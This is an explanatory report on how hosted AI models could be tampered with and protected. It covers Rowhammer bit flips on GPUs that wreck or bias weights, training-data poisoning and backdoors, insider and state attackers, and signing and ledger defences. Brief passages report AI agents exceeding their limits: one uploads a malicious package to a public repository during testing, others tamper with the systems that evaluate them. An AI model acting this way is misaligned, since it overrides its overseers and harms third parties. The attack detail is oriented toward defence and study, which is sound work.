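The problem has become worse as manufacturers pack cells more tightly. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports that flipping a bit took about 139,000 activations in DDR3, an older type of main memory, but only about 10,000 in the later DDR4. Manufacturers added a defense that refreshes the neighbors of frequently activated rows, but it can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly evaded it.

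### Why one flipped bit can matter

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, five bits hold an exponent *e* and ten bits hold a fraction *f*. For a positive number, the value is normally:

2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1,024)

The number 0.5 has *f* = 0 and *e* = 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the first digit gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005.

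Most weights in a model are smaller than 1, and in the float16 format, flipping the top exponent bit usually makes such a weight 65,536 times larger. That weight then dominates the sums it contributes to, and the error passes to every later layer. In bfloat16, which many language models use and which has eight exponent bits, the same flip would turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Formats that store weights as 8-bit whole numbers are less fragile, because one flip can change a weight by at most half of its range.

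### GPUHammer

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX A6000. This is a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a type of memory made for graphics cards. The researchers searched four of its banks, which are groups of rows in a memory chip, and found eight flips, with at least one in every bank. Hu and colleagues say the search took roughly 30 hours.

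The team then flipped the top exponent bit of a single weight in each of five well-known image-recognition models: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. Accuracy fell below 1 percent in all five. In the team's most striking case, it fell from 80 to 0.1 percent. The models choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would also achieve 0.1 percent.

The attack requires the attacker and the victim to take turns on one GPU, with the victim's data staying in memory while the attacker's program runs. The attacker must also be able to run their own GPU programs and get the victim's weights into memory locations where bits flip. Lin and colleagues point to cloud tools that let different users share a GPU this way, including one from Google.

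They also assumed that error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra stored bits to detect and repair flips, was off. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and recommended turning ECC on. On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25 percent of the memory and can slow a model by up to 10 percent.

### From a flipped bit to control of the server

A page table maps each of a program's addresses to a location in physical memory. GPUs keep these tables in their own memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped a bit in the attacker's own page table so that one entry pointed to another page table. The attacker's program could then edit that table and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory.

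The researchers used this access to steal cryptographic keys and copy a language model's weights. They also changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of the five image models fell from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, while their running time changed by less than 7 percent. The weights were intact, so even checking them in memory would not have detected the change.

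From there the attack moved to the server's main processor. A GPU exchanges messages with its driver through shared areas of main memory, and NVIDIA's driver used many of the values in those areas without checking them. The attacker's program overwrote some of these values and gained full administrator rights, which let it alter a model in any way that someone who controls the host can. The IOMMU's memory protection did not prevent this because the GPU needs access to the shared areas. NVIDIA could block this step by making the driver check the values, but that would not stop the bit flips.

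GPUBreach works only with ECC off. This is realistic, since Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

The GDDRHammer team independently gained access to a server's main memory from a GPU, though its attack worked only with the IOMMU off. Hu and colleagues also tested 25 GPUs and found bit flips on nearly all the A6000s among them. This matters because GPUHammer's flips all came from one card, which might have been unusually vulnerable.

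### How GPUThor gets past error correction

The A6000 appears to store one byte of ECC for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit in those 16 bytes and to detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, in which case the hardware flips a fourth bit that was correct and reports the error as corrected.

Early GPU attacks caused so few flips that two of them were unlikely to land in the same 16 bytes. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to disturb rows much more intensely. They compared it with the GPUHammer method on four banks of each of four cards, with ECC off:

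| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | Cases of two flips in 16 bytes | Cases of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

With so many flips available, taking over a server with an A6000 took 1.1 minutes instead of 21.9 hours.

The team then turned ECC on and repeated the search on the A6000. Four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it miscorrected without raising an alarm. The researchers could test with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards did not let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) incorrectly reports that the takeover worked on all four cards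 with ECC enabled.

When ECC detects an error it can't correct, the GPU stops every program and needs a reset. An attacker could cause such an error about once an hour, which Lin and colleagues estimate would make a cloud server unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. But the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and a program that has just corrupted its own page table can use that time to take over the server if the IOMMU is off. The silent triple flip allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

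These demonstrations had ECC enabled and used a card with only one customer. They show a restricted program gaining control of its own server, which would then expose anyone else who uses that server. They don't show one customer directly changing another's weights with ECC enabled, which would be much harder because one of the very rare triple flips would have to land in exactly the right place.

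ECC is still worth turning on. It stops the earlier attacks and makes others easier to detect, because an attack sharply increases the number of corrected errors. However, the GPU's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an operator has to notice the rise early. In August 2026, NVIDIA recommended combining ECC with the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and reviewing how customers share GPUs, according to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers. A new driver alone does not fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

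### Which GPUs are vulnerable

The published tests cover only a small part of NVIDIA's range:

| Memory | GPUs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, Ampere generation | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Flips on all four models |
| GDDR6, Ampere generation | A10, RTX 3080 Mobile | No flips found |
| GDDR6, Ada generation | L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards | No flips found by the GPUThor team |
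| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No flips found |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | A30, A100 | No flips found |

The big accelerators in AI data centers use HBM, a type of memory made of stacked chips. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100 with the GPUHammer method, and the stronger GPUThor method caused none on an A30. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA also reports that GPUThor's patterns caused no flips in HBM2e, a version of HBM.

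This doesn't make HBM immune. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations, not far above the 12,300 to 15,800 that GPUThor needed on GDDR6. The laboratory equipment controlled the chips directly, but a customer's program would have to work through a GPU and get past the memory's built-in defenses. The GPUThor team tried its patterns on only one gigabyte of memory in each GPU that showed no flips, and a different pattern might still cause them.

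The H100 and later accelerators use HBM3 or newer memory, which has additional ECC inside the chips. Lin and colleagues think this probably hides single flips, but warn that attacks causing several flips at once might get past it. They base this on the design and give no test results for the H100.

News coverage has also raised the possibility of a takeover on the A100. Lin and colleagues say only that the A100's ECC has the same limits, so triple flips could get past it if someone managed to cause them. According to NVIDIA, recent data center GPUs like this one can limit the effects of a memory error so that unaffected applications keep running, which makes it harder for one customer to crash everyone else's programs.

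None of these studies demonstrated flips on an AMD card. AMD's security bulletin *GPUHammer* (2025) lists the company's GDDR6 graphics cards and says ECC will help protect them. AMD published it in December 2025, before GPUThor showed that ECC can fail.

### Wrecking a model and steering it

An attacker doesn't need much precision to wreck a model. In a model with 16-bit weights, one bit in sixteen is the top exponent bit of a weight, and flipping it can greatly enlarge that weight. Enlarging any one of a great many weights could ruin the model's answers. But the damage is obvious, and reloading the weights from disk will fix it.

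Steering a model means changing particular bits and leaving the rest alone. In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of bit flips that would change a language model's opinions. They used three open-weight models with roughly 3, 7 and 14 billion weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. In one test they tried to make the model favor Coca-Cola and disparage Pepsi, and in another they tried to make it cast doubt on climate change.

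To compare the two brands, they used a language classifier that rates how favorably a reply *y* describes a brand, from −1 to 1. If Φ(*y*, *A*) is the rating for the promoted brand and Φ(*y*, *B*) the rating for its rival, the attack tries to maximize the average of

Φ(*y*, *A*) − Φ(*y*, *B*)

while flipping no more than a fixed number of bits. Trying every combination would be impossible, so the method uses gradients to estimate which bits affect this score the most. It also penalizes changes to the model's other behavior. Yan and colleagues report that a few flips were enough to shift all three models' opinions significantly, with limited effects on other tasks. The slant needed no trigger and held up when they reworded the questions.

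The study is evidence that flipping a handful of bits can bias a model, but not that an attacker could flip those bits in a data center. Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker can already flip chosen bits in the victim's memory, and cite earlier Rowhammer research to show that this is feasible. They don't list a hardware attack among their contributions, so they most likely made the changes in software. Some of the research they cite concerns phone memory and ordinary main memory, which are very different from the memory of a data center GPU.

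An attacker using Rowhammer can't simply choose which bits to flip. Even on the A5000, the most vulnerable card in the GPUThor tests, only about one bit in 23,000 flipped. Each bit the attacker wants to change would have to be stored in one of those vulnerable cells, and the cell would have to flip in the required direction. An attack that needs several specific flips is therefore harder than one that needs a single destructive flip, and each additional bit makes it harder still.

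Lin and colleagues mention earlier work that used Rowhammer on a GPU to make language models comply with harmful requests. A related study, *PrisonBreak* (Coalson and colleagues, 2025), did this with at most 25 targeted bit flips. Switching off refusals may be easier than giving a model a believable slant, because the attacker only has to weaken one behavior and can keep trying different requests.

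GPUBreach suggests a more practical route to biased answers. An attacker who gains access to all of the GPU's memory can write any values they like, regardless of where the weak cells are. They could then make a rank-one edit in memory, as Stealthium's malicious library did, or rewrite the system prompt on the host. GPUBreach only demonstrates wrecking models and stealing data, and none of these studies carried out the whole sequence from a flipped bit to convincingly biased answers. But each part has worked separately, at least on a vulnerable card or a small model.

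### How often AI services share a GPU

A server often processes several chatbot users' requests on one GPU at the same time. This kind of sharing doesn't allow Rowhammer, because the attacker has to run a specially written program on the GPU, and chatbot users can send only text and images.

Large AI services have little reason to let outsiders run programs on the GPUs that serve their main models. Each of these models fills several GPUs. A 350-gigabyte model, for example, would need at least eight A6000 cards for its weights alone, which would leave little room for anyone else's program. The GPUs are also expensive, and a busy service can keep them fully occupied with its own work. None of the studies measured how common sharing is, but it is probably rare for the leading chatbots. Because of this, and because no one has demonstrated bit flips on HBM accelerators, another customer on the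 same hardware is one of the less likely sources of bias in a major AI service.

Renting GPUs by the hour is more common, but it usually gives each customer a whole GPU. A bit flip in one customer's data does not affect the next customer, who loads a fresh copy of their own model. An attacker who took over the host could affect later customers if they managed to leave something behind in the server's software or firmware.

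The risk is higher for small models on workstation cards. A model with a few billion weights leaves most of a 48-gigabyte card empty, so a hosting company can save money by letting several customers take turns on it. University clusters and companies' internal servers often have many users too. OSG advises its members to prioritize shared systems, GDDR6 cards and machines on which users can run any GPU program they like.

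Some GPUs that serve only one customer still run code that the customer has no reason to trust. The Next Web's examples are a package that a training script downloads and an AI agent in a sandbox. If such a program has access to a vulnerable GPU, Rowhammer could let it escape its restrictions and reach a model elsewhere on the same server.

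## Who could do this, and has it happened?

Most of the experiments described so far start with an attacker who already has the necessary access. In a real data center, some people have that access through their jobs, and a government may be able to demand it, but everyone else has to break in.

### Who could get write access

An outside hacker needs a software flaw, a stolen password or a carelessly configured system. Careless configuration is common in AI clusters. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) found more than 200,000 internet-facing servers running Ray, an open-source program that distributes AI jobs across many machines. Ray's developers intend it only for closed networks. Some of the servers were decoys meant to attract attackers, but many belonged to startups, research labs and cloud-hosted AI projects.

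An employee may not have to break in. Engineers who run training jobs, release models or edit prompts can already write to the files an attacker would need to change, and they know which changes their colleagues would notice. An outsider who steals an engineer's login gets the same permissions but lacks this knowledge. The experts RAND (2024) interviewed for its report on model weight theft generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

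Contractors may have physical access to the hardware. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn about colocation sites, where rival companies may keep equipment in the same building. By their figures, over nine in ten of the world's public data centers are colocation sites, which hold about 20 percent of all computing capacity. Short-term local contractors often do the routine maintenance, and one with regular access could get past keycard doors and cameras to replace a component with an altered one. Shah and Feldman mainly worry about parts that send information out. Using an altered part to bias a model is harder, because the part must also reach the memory or files that hold the model and change them in a way that serves the attacker.

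Other contractors work remotely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* describes an April 2026 investigation into a small group from a private online forum. The group reportedly reached an unreleased model through a system reserved for Anthropic's outside vendors, partly by using one member's access from a job at a contractor. The article covers use of the model and does not mention any change to it.

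A hardware supplier could alter firmware or components before the operator first switches the machine on. But the supplier doesn't know which model the machine will run two years later, so hidden access would be more useful to it than a bias built in beforehand. Shah and Feldman report that the US Commerce Department drafted a restriction on Chinese equipment in American data centers, and that the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026.

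A host government can use its laws, police and intelligence services against the companies that run a site. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services carry out such operations at home. A US rule of January 2025 restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman consider the rule effectively defunct. A government with enough power over a developer could also order it to change the model's answers, which would require no intrusion.

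Human attackers can use AI agents as tools, but agents can also break into systems that nobody asked them to attack. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software during a test. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Programs that serve models import packages from the same repository, so an agent could conceivably reach an inference server this way. An agent that a developer allows to edit code or start training jobs already has roughly an employee's access.

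### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It sorted attackers by resources and capabilities into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It also defined five security levels, each meant to stop one class and all weaker ones.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
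| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Intelligence agencies able to run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A handful of operations worldwide |

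RAND put a disgruntled employee in the same class as a famous criminal gang because it judged that defending against either takes a similar investment. Contractors and suppliers could belong to almost any class, depending on who is behind them. The scale dates from 2024, and AI agents may since have given small groups skills that used to require a large staff.

RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time. Its experts also disagreed about what the top two levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

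The RAND report covers only theft. It excludes the integrity of models, and it omits data poisoning because poisoning is unlikely to be part of a theft. Much of its analysis still applies to tampering, because software flaws, stolen passwords, corrupt suppliers, bribed employees and physical break-ins can also give an attacker write access. Some of the SL3 measures would help against tampering too, such as requiring several people to approve sensitive actions and comparing machines with an approved configuration.

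Other parts of the analysis don't apply to tampering. Attackers can copy a model by eavesdropping or by reconstructing it from its answers, but these methods can't change it. A thief can take any copy of the weights, including a forgotten one on a poorly protected server, but tampering with that copy has no effect unless someone puts it into service. RAND's strictest controls protect the weights, so a company could reach a high security level for them and still leave its system prompts in a database that dozens of people can edit. A security level is therefore only a rough guide to how well a company could resist tampering.

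Companies don't always aim to stop the most capable attackers. Anthropic says the security measures in its ASL-3 standard, a set of safeguards for more capable models, protect weights against "non-state threat actors". An earlier version of its policy, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, covered criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights counted as sophisticated, though these people are among the best placed to tamper with a model.

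### What intruders have actually altered

There is no publicly known case of an outside intruder secretly biasing a hosted model. The best-documented case of slanted answers, Grok's in May 2025, came from an employee's edit to a prompt. In several other incidents, intruders gained access to AI systems, but what they changed varied widely.

| Incident | Who was responsible | What they altered |
|---|---|---|
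| ByteDance, June and July 2024 | An intern, according to the company | Code and training tasks in one research project |
| ShadowRay, 2024 and 2025 | Outside criminals | Software on hijacked servers; no reported change to a model |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | AI agents under test | Company systems, including evaluation settings |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | A security startup's AI agents | Nothing reported |

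The ByteDance case comes closest to tampering with a model during training. The company, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) reports the allegation that the intern deliberately sabotaged a team's training tasks by manipulating code and making unauthorized changes. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said the intern acted out of a grievance over how it allocated resources.

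Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, describes posts on Chinese social media that claimed up to $10 million in damage and said a ByteDance intern had attended meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance called the rumors about the losses and the involvement of 8,000 GPUs "seriously exaggerated" and said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

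If the allegations are true, one intern disrupted training for two months. The sabotage apparently made colleagues' work fail, which gave them a reason to investigate. They would have had much less reason if training had run normally but produced a slanted result. Nobody has alleged that the intern tried to teach a model anything, so the case is evidence about insider access but not about biased answers.

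The ShadowRay intruders came from outside. On one server, Lumelsky and Elbaz found network storage that held 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Someone who can run programs on such a machine may well be able to overwrite a model file, but the intruders are reported only to have mined cryptocurrency, stolen passwords and database credentials, and flooded other websites with traffic. The researchers work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, so they had good reason to publicize any altered model they found, but they did not describe checking the models for changes.

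OpenAI's agents tampered with company systems on July 19, 2026, and targeted the automated systems that evaluated the models' performance. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the tampering did not ultimately affect the records those systems reviewed.

In the October 2026 case, the startup Cathedral was testing Anthropic's security under a program that invites outside researchers to report flaws. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT software in under 12 hours. The agents could read salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights.

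The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says that Cathedral overstated the national security implications and did not disclose all of its testing, while Cathedral says it minimized its access to data. Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into its software before turning to a business product from another company (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). That suggests the systems closer to the model were better protected. Still, a hostile intruder could learn from internal messages which employees can change a model or its prompts, and whose passwords are worth stealing.

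### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

RAND gives two reasons to expect many attacks to stay secret. Most advanced hacking groups keep their access for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the silence is worth. If each attack has an independent chance *d* of becoming public, the chance that *n* attacks all stay secret is:

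(1 − *d*)^*n*

If *d* were 5 percent, there would be about a 60 percent chance that ten attacks would all stay secret, and about an 8 percent chance that 50 would. The lack of reports would then be fair evidence that there haven't been 50 attacks, but very weak evidence that there haven't been ten. If *d* were 50 percent, even ten attacks would almost certainly have produced at least one report. Nobody knows the value of *d*, but it is probably lower for biasing than for most other attacks. Extortionists announce themselves and stolen data often turns up for sale, whereas a mild slant looks like an ordinary flaw in a model. A company that found a slant could also restore the approved version without telling anyone.

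The value of *d* also depends on the target. Journalists, researchers and competitors constantly test the leading chatbots, so a strong slant on a popular subject would probably become public. Far fewer people would notice a backdoor with an obscure trigger, or a slant in a model that only one hospital uses, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened.

### What an attacker would gain

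An intruder in an AI data center can profit in several ways, most of them simpler than biasing a model's answers. Lumelsky and Elbaz found one hijacked cluster that would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent, and a criminal mining cryptocurrency on it would earn money from the first day. Ransom and disruption require the victim to notice the attack, and a thief who steals a model keeps it even if the victim discovers the theft an hour later.

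A biased model is useful to the attacker mainly while nobody knows about the bias. If a slant is worth *b* a day to the attacker and has a probability *h* of being discovered each day, it lasts about 1/*h* days on average, and its total value is roughly *b*/*h*. With a 1 percent daily chance of discovery, it would last about 100 days on average. Making the slant stronger might double *b*, but if it also tripled *h*, the total value would fall by a third. Attackers therefore have reason to prefer mild slants on narrow subjects, although the effects of such slants are also the hardest for them to measure.

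Making a model insert flaws into code is an exception, because restoring the model does not repair software it has already weakened. This would suit an intelligence service that wants access to particular organizations. The attacker could also tell whether it had worked more easily than with an attempt to change public opinion.

Attackers who want to influence opinion have cheaper options than breaking into a data center. They can post text for crawlers to collect, as described earlier, or release a slanted model of their own. A break-in makes more sense when the target trusts one particular model and the attacker can't influence its answers any other way. An employee with strong political views is a different case, because they already have access and may care little about profit.

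Tampering can also put more valuable access at risk. A spy who has been reading a company's files for a year could lose that access if someone investigates an odd answer from the model, so many intelligence services would do better to keep reading.

### Would a state do it?

People who expect states to sabotage AI data centers point to capability and motive. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, argued in a 2025 report that every American AI data center was vulnerable to China. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that they described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could shut down a $2 billion site for six months to a year. Many replacement parts come from China, which could delay their shipment. They also said they had learned of one theft of intellectual property from a major company's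 AI data center, and of a failed attack on a component at a similar site that could have closed the site for months.

States can also spread the cost of their hacking tools over many operations, so RAND warns against judging how likely an attack is by what it would cost to develop from scratch. RAND cites a statement by a former FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. After the Cathedral intrusion, a US official told the *Washington Post* that if a new startup could do this, China might not be far behind. But Cathedral is not a typical new startup. According to Tangermann, it has raised $160 million and has contracts with at least three federal agencies.

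Most of the evidence for this view is about other kinds of harm. The Gladstone report uses "sabotage" to mean putting a site out of action, and the parts it lists as concerns include generators and electrical transformers, which can't be used to change a model's weights. The public version also leaves out how the cheapest attack works, so outsiders can't check the estimate. OpenAI said the report's claims about OpenAI's security appeared to be outdated.

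The opposing view draws on the history of cyberattacks. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that theorists, journalists and US government sources have long expected cyber operations to have broad, lasting strategic effects, but that such effects have been rare. Attackers struggled to predict what their operations would do and to assemble enough experts to carry them out on a large scale. An attacker who biased a model to change a country's politics would also have to predict how the altered answers would affect people's decisions.

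This record is less reassuring about attacks with narrow aims, because Sulmeyer describes most past cyber operations as tactical, and adding flaws to one ministry's software would be tactical too. The record also largely predates AI agents that can do much of the expert work, and Sulmeyer's paper is about what such agents might change. On present evidence, a state seems more likely to steal a model or disable a data center than to bias a model's answers. If a state did bias a model, a hidden change aimed at a few organizations would make more sense than propaganda for millions of users.

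### The five attack paths compared

An attacker's choice of path would depend largely on their position. An employee would probably edit a prompt or the training code, while an outside hacker would use whichever system they could break into first. A hardware supplier is better placed to reach memory than training data. A state has the most options and could combine several, for example by stealing a model to prepare an edit and then bribing an engineer to install it.

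The ratings below are judgments based on the experiments and incidents described so far. The chance of discovery assumes that the operator keeps access logs and approved copies of its files. Without them, every path would be harder to detect.

| Path | Access needed | Skill | Persistence | Chance of discovery | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning training data | Write access to training files, or web text that survives filtering | Low for gibberish, moderate for useful behaviors | Long if the behavior survives later training, since every copy of the model has it | Low from answers if there is a trigger; moderate from file records | Good for narrow behaviors in small models; limited for commercial ones |
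| Altering stored weights | Write access to the checkpoint or release software | Moderate for retraining, high for calculated edits | Until someone restores the approved file | High if the operator compares files, otherwise low | Good for backdoors, including one in a 176-billion-weight model; slants tested only in smaller models |
| Changing prompts, templates or other software | An administrator's or product developer's account | Low | Until someone reviews or replaces the text or code | High for crude changes, lower for those with a trigger | Strongest, with real incidents as well as experiments |
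| Altering a model in memory | Control of the serving program, operating system, network hardware or management controller | High | Until the model reloads, or longer if the attacker keeps a foothold | Low with ordinary security software | Moderate; demonstrations by security companies, with few published figures |
| Flipping bits as a co-tenant | Permission to run programs on the same vulnerable GPU | Very high | Until the model reloads, or longer after a takeover of the server | Moderate, because attacks often cause memory errors or crashes | Good for wrecking models and taking over servers with certain workstation cards; no full demonstration of biased answers |

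## How can data, weights and software be kept from unapproved change?

An operator can restrict who can change a file and set up checks to detect unapproved changes. Most of these measures are ordinary computer security. They work well for finished files but less well during training, when the weights are supposed to change constantly.

### How a hash and a signature reveal a changed file

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, or hash, which people usually write as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one bit of a terabyte-sized checkpoint also produces a completely different hash. To make an altered file with the same hash as the original, an attacker would have to try around 2^256 versions, far more than any computer could try.

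Comparing hashes helps only if the operator has the right hash to compare with. An intruder who replaces a model can also replace a hash that someone left in the same folder. Digital signatures solve this with a pair of linked keys, a private one that the publisher keeps secret and a public one that anyone can have:

1. The publisher computes the hash of every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
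2. The publisher signs the list with the private key.
3. Before loading the model, the operator uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to the list.
4. The operator computes the hashes of its own copy and compares them with the list.

If an intruder has changed a file, step 4 fails. If the intruder has also edited the list to match, step 3 fails, because making a new signature requires the private key.

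According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its online catalog since March 2025. It uses an open standard, OpenSSF Model Signing, that covers the weights, settings files and tokenizer as a unit. The tokenizer is the table that converts text into the numbers a model reads, and the model's output back into text. If an intruder swapped the entries for two companies' names, the model would describe one company under the other's name, even with its weights untouched. The signature also covers a chat template if the publisher packages it with the model. An operator that adds its own system prompt or adapter has to sign that separately.

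Signing protects a model only if someone checks the signature. The safest arrangement is for the serving software to do the check and refuse any model that fails, so that nobody can skip it in a hurry.

The check is cheap. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing a one-terabyte checkpoint takes:

1,000 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 500 seconds, or a little over 8 minutes

SHA-256 has to process a file in order from beginning to end, so several processors can't share the work. But an operator can split the checkpoint into 64 pieces, hash them at the same time and sign the list of 64 hashes. This takes about 8 seconds if the storage system can deliver 128 gigabytes a second, though storage speed may be the limiting factor. Even without splitting, hashing the checkpoint every hour would keep one processor core busy only 14 percent of the time.

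### What a signature can't show

A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but the file may already have been bad. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The text entered the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and let users get around the model's safeguards. If the developer had signed that data when it arrived, it would have passed every later signature check. A model that picks up a backdoor in training can get a valid signature in the same way.

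Filtering the data before signing it helps, but the filter has to be extremely good. Banerjee and Aarne start from the finding that 250 documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor. If a filter removed 99.9 percent of planted text, they reason, an attacker would have to plant about 1,000 times as much. That is roughly 300 million tokens, which is only 0.0003 percent of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens.

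Signing keys are another weak point. An intruder who steals the private key can sign an altered model, and it will pass every signature check. An intruder who controls a release server that can request signatures may not need to steal the key. Operators can keep the key in a separate device that signs files without revealing it, and require two people to approve each signature. They can also record every signature in a log that the release server can't edit, so unexpected ones stand out. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners' *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends signature methods that resist quantum computers, since a powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private keys behind many of today's signatures.

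Servers also need a current list of approved versions, because old versions still have valid signatures. To catch changes made after loading, Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking models in use against their approved hashes, ideally with hardware that enforces the check.

Unapproved change is hardest to prevent during training. A developer can sign each checkpoint as the training job writes it and verify the signature before resuming from it. This protects the saved file, but not the weights in memory between checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing a snapshot of the weights, data batch, settings and random numbers used at every step, but expect this to overwhelm storage systems. For a one-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, the weights alone would take up 100 petabytes.

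They consider repeatable training more promising. An auditor would start from one signed checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint exactly. Any outside interference with the weights would show up as a mismatch. Large training runs aren't exactly repeatable today, partly because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors.

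### Keeping a history of the training data

Training data is easier to protect than weights because it doesn't have to change once the developer has prepared it. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners recommend that whoever acquires a dataset sign it on arrival and anyone who later revises it sign the revision. Each change should be documented and the changed data stored as a new entry, so that the old version remains available.

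The agencies also want developers to record these changes in a ledger that people can add to but not edit. One way to build such a ledger is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one. If *H* is the hash function and *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, its hash is:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Editing entry 50 changes *h*₅₀, which changes *h*₅₁ and every hash after it. An intruder could recalculate the whole chain, so someone has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the intruder can't reach it.

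Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the web address of text from the web and when it was collected, which would have helped a developer find and remove Pliny's files. For text written by an AI model, they suggest recording which model wrote it. That record is useful because hidden traits, like the preference for German that Clarke and colleagues passed on through lists of numbers, transfer best when a model trains on its own output. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known malicious samples in the incoming data. If the filter lets them through, someone may have replaced or weakened it.

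In the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) go further and call for custody records that track data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. Current methods can't reliably trace a large model's behavior back to particular documents, so the last part isn't yet feasible. A more realistic goal is to log which files each training step read. With those logs, investigators could at least find out after a break-in whether a poisoned file had entered a training run and which checkpoints came before it.

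None of this stops someone who is allowed to change the data from doing so dishonestly. An annotator who deliberately mislabels replies can still sign the wrong labels, though investigators can use the signature to identify whose work to examine.

### Staff, buildings and suppliers

Hashes and signatures mostly reveal changes. Preventing them is largely a matter of controlling who can reach the files and machines.

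| Control | What it mainly blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: only the access each job needs | Poisoning of data or overwriting of weights through most staff accounts | People whose job requires write access |
| Approval by two people | One insider's change to data, weights or prompts | Two people working together; careless approval |
| Write-once storage and logs | Overwriting of training data and checkpoints; erasing of evidence | Poison that was there when the file was stored |
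| Separate management network | Takeover of management controllers, and changes to memory that start there | An intruder on an administrator's computer |
| Vetting of staff and contractors | Insiders with a suspicious history | Someone who develops a grievance later |
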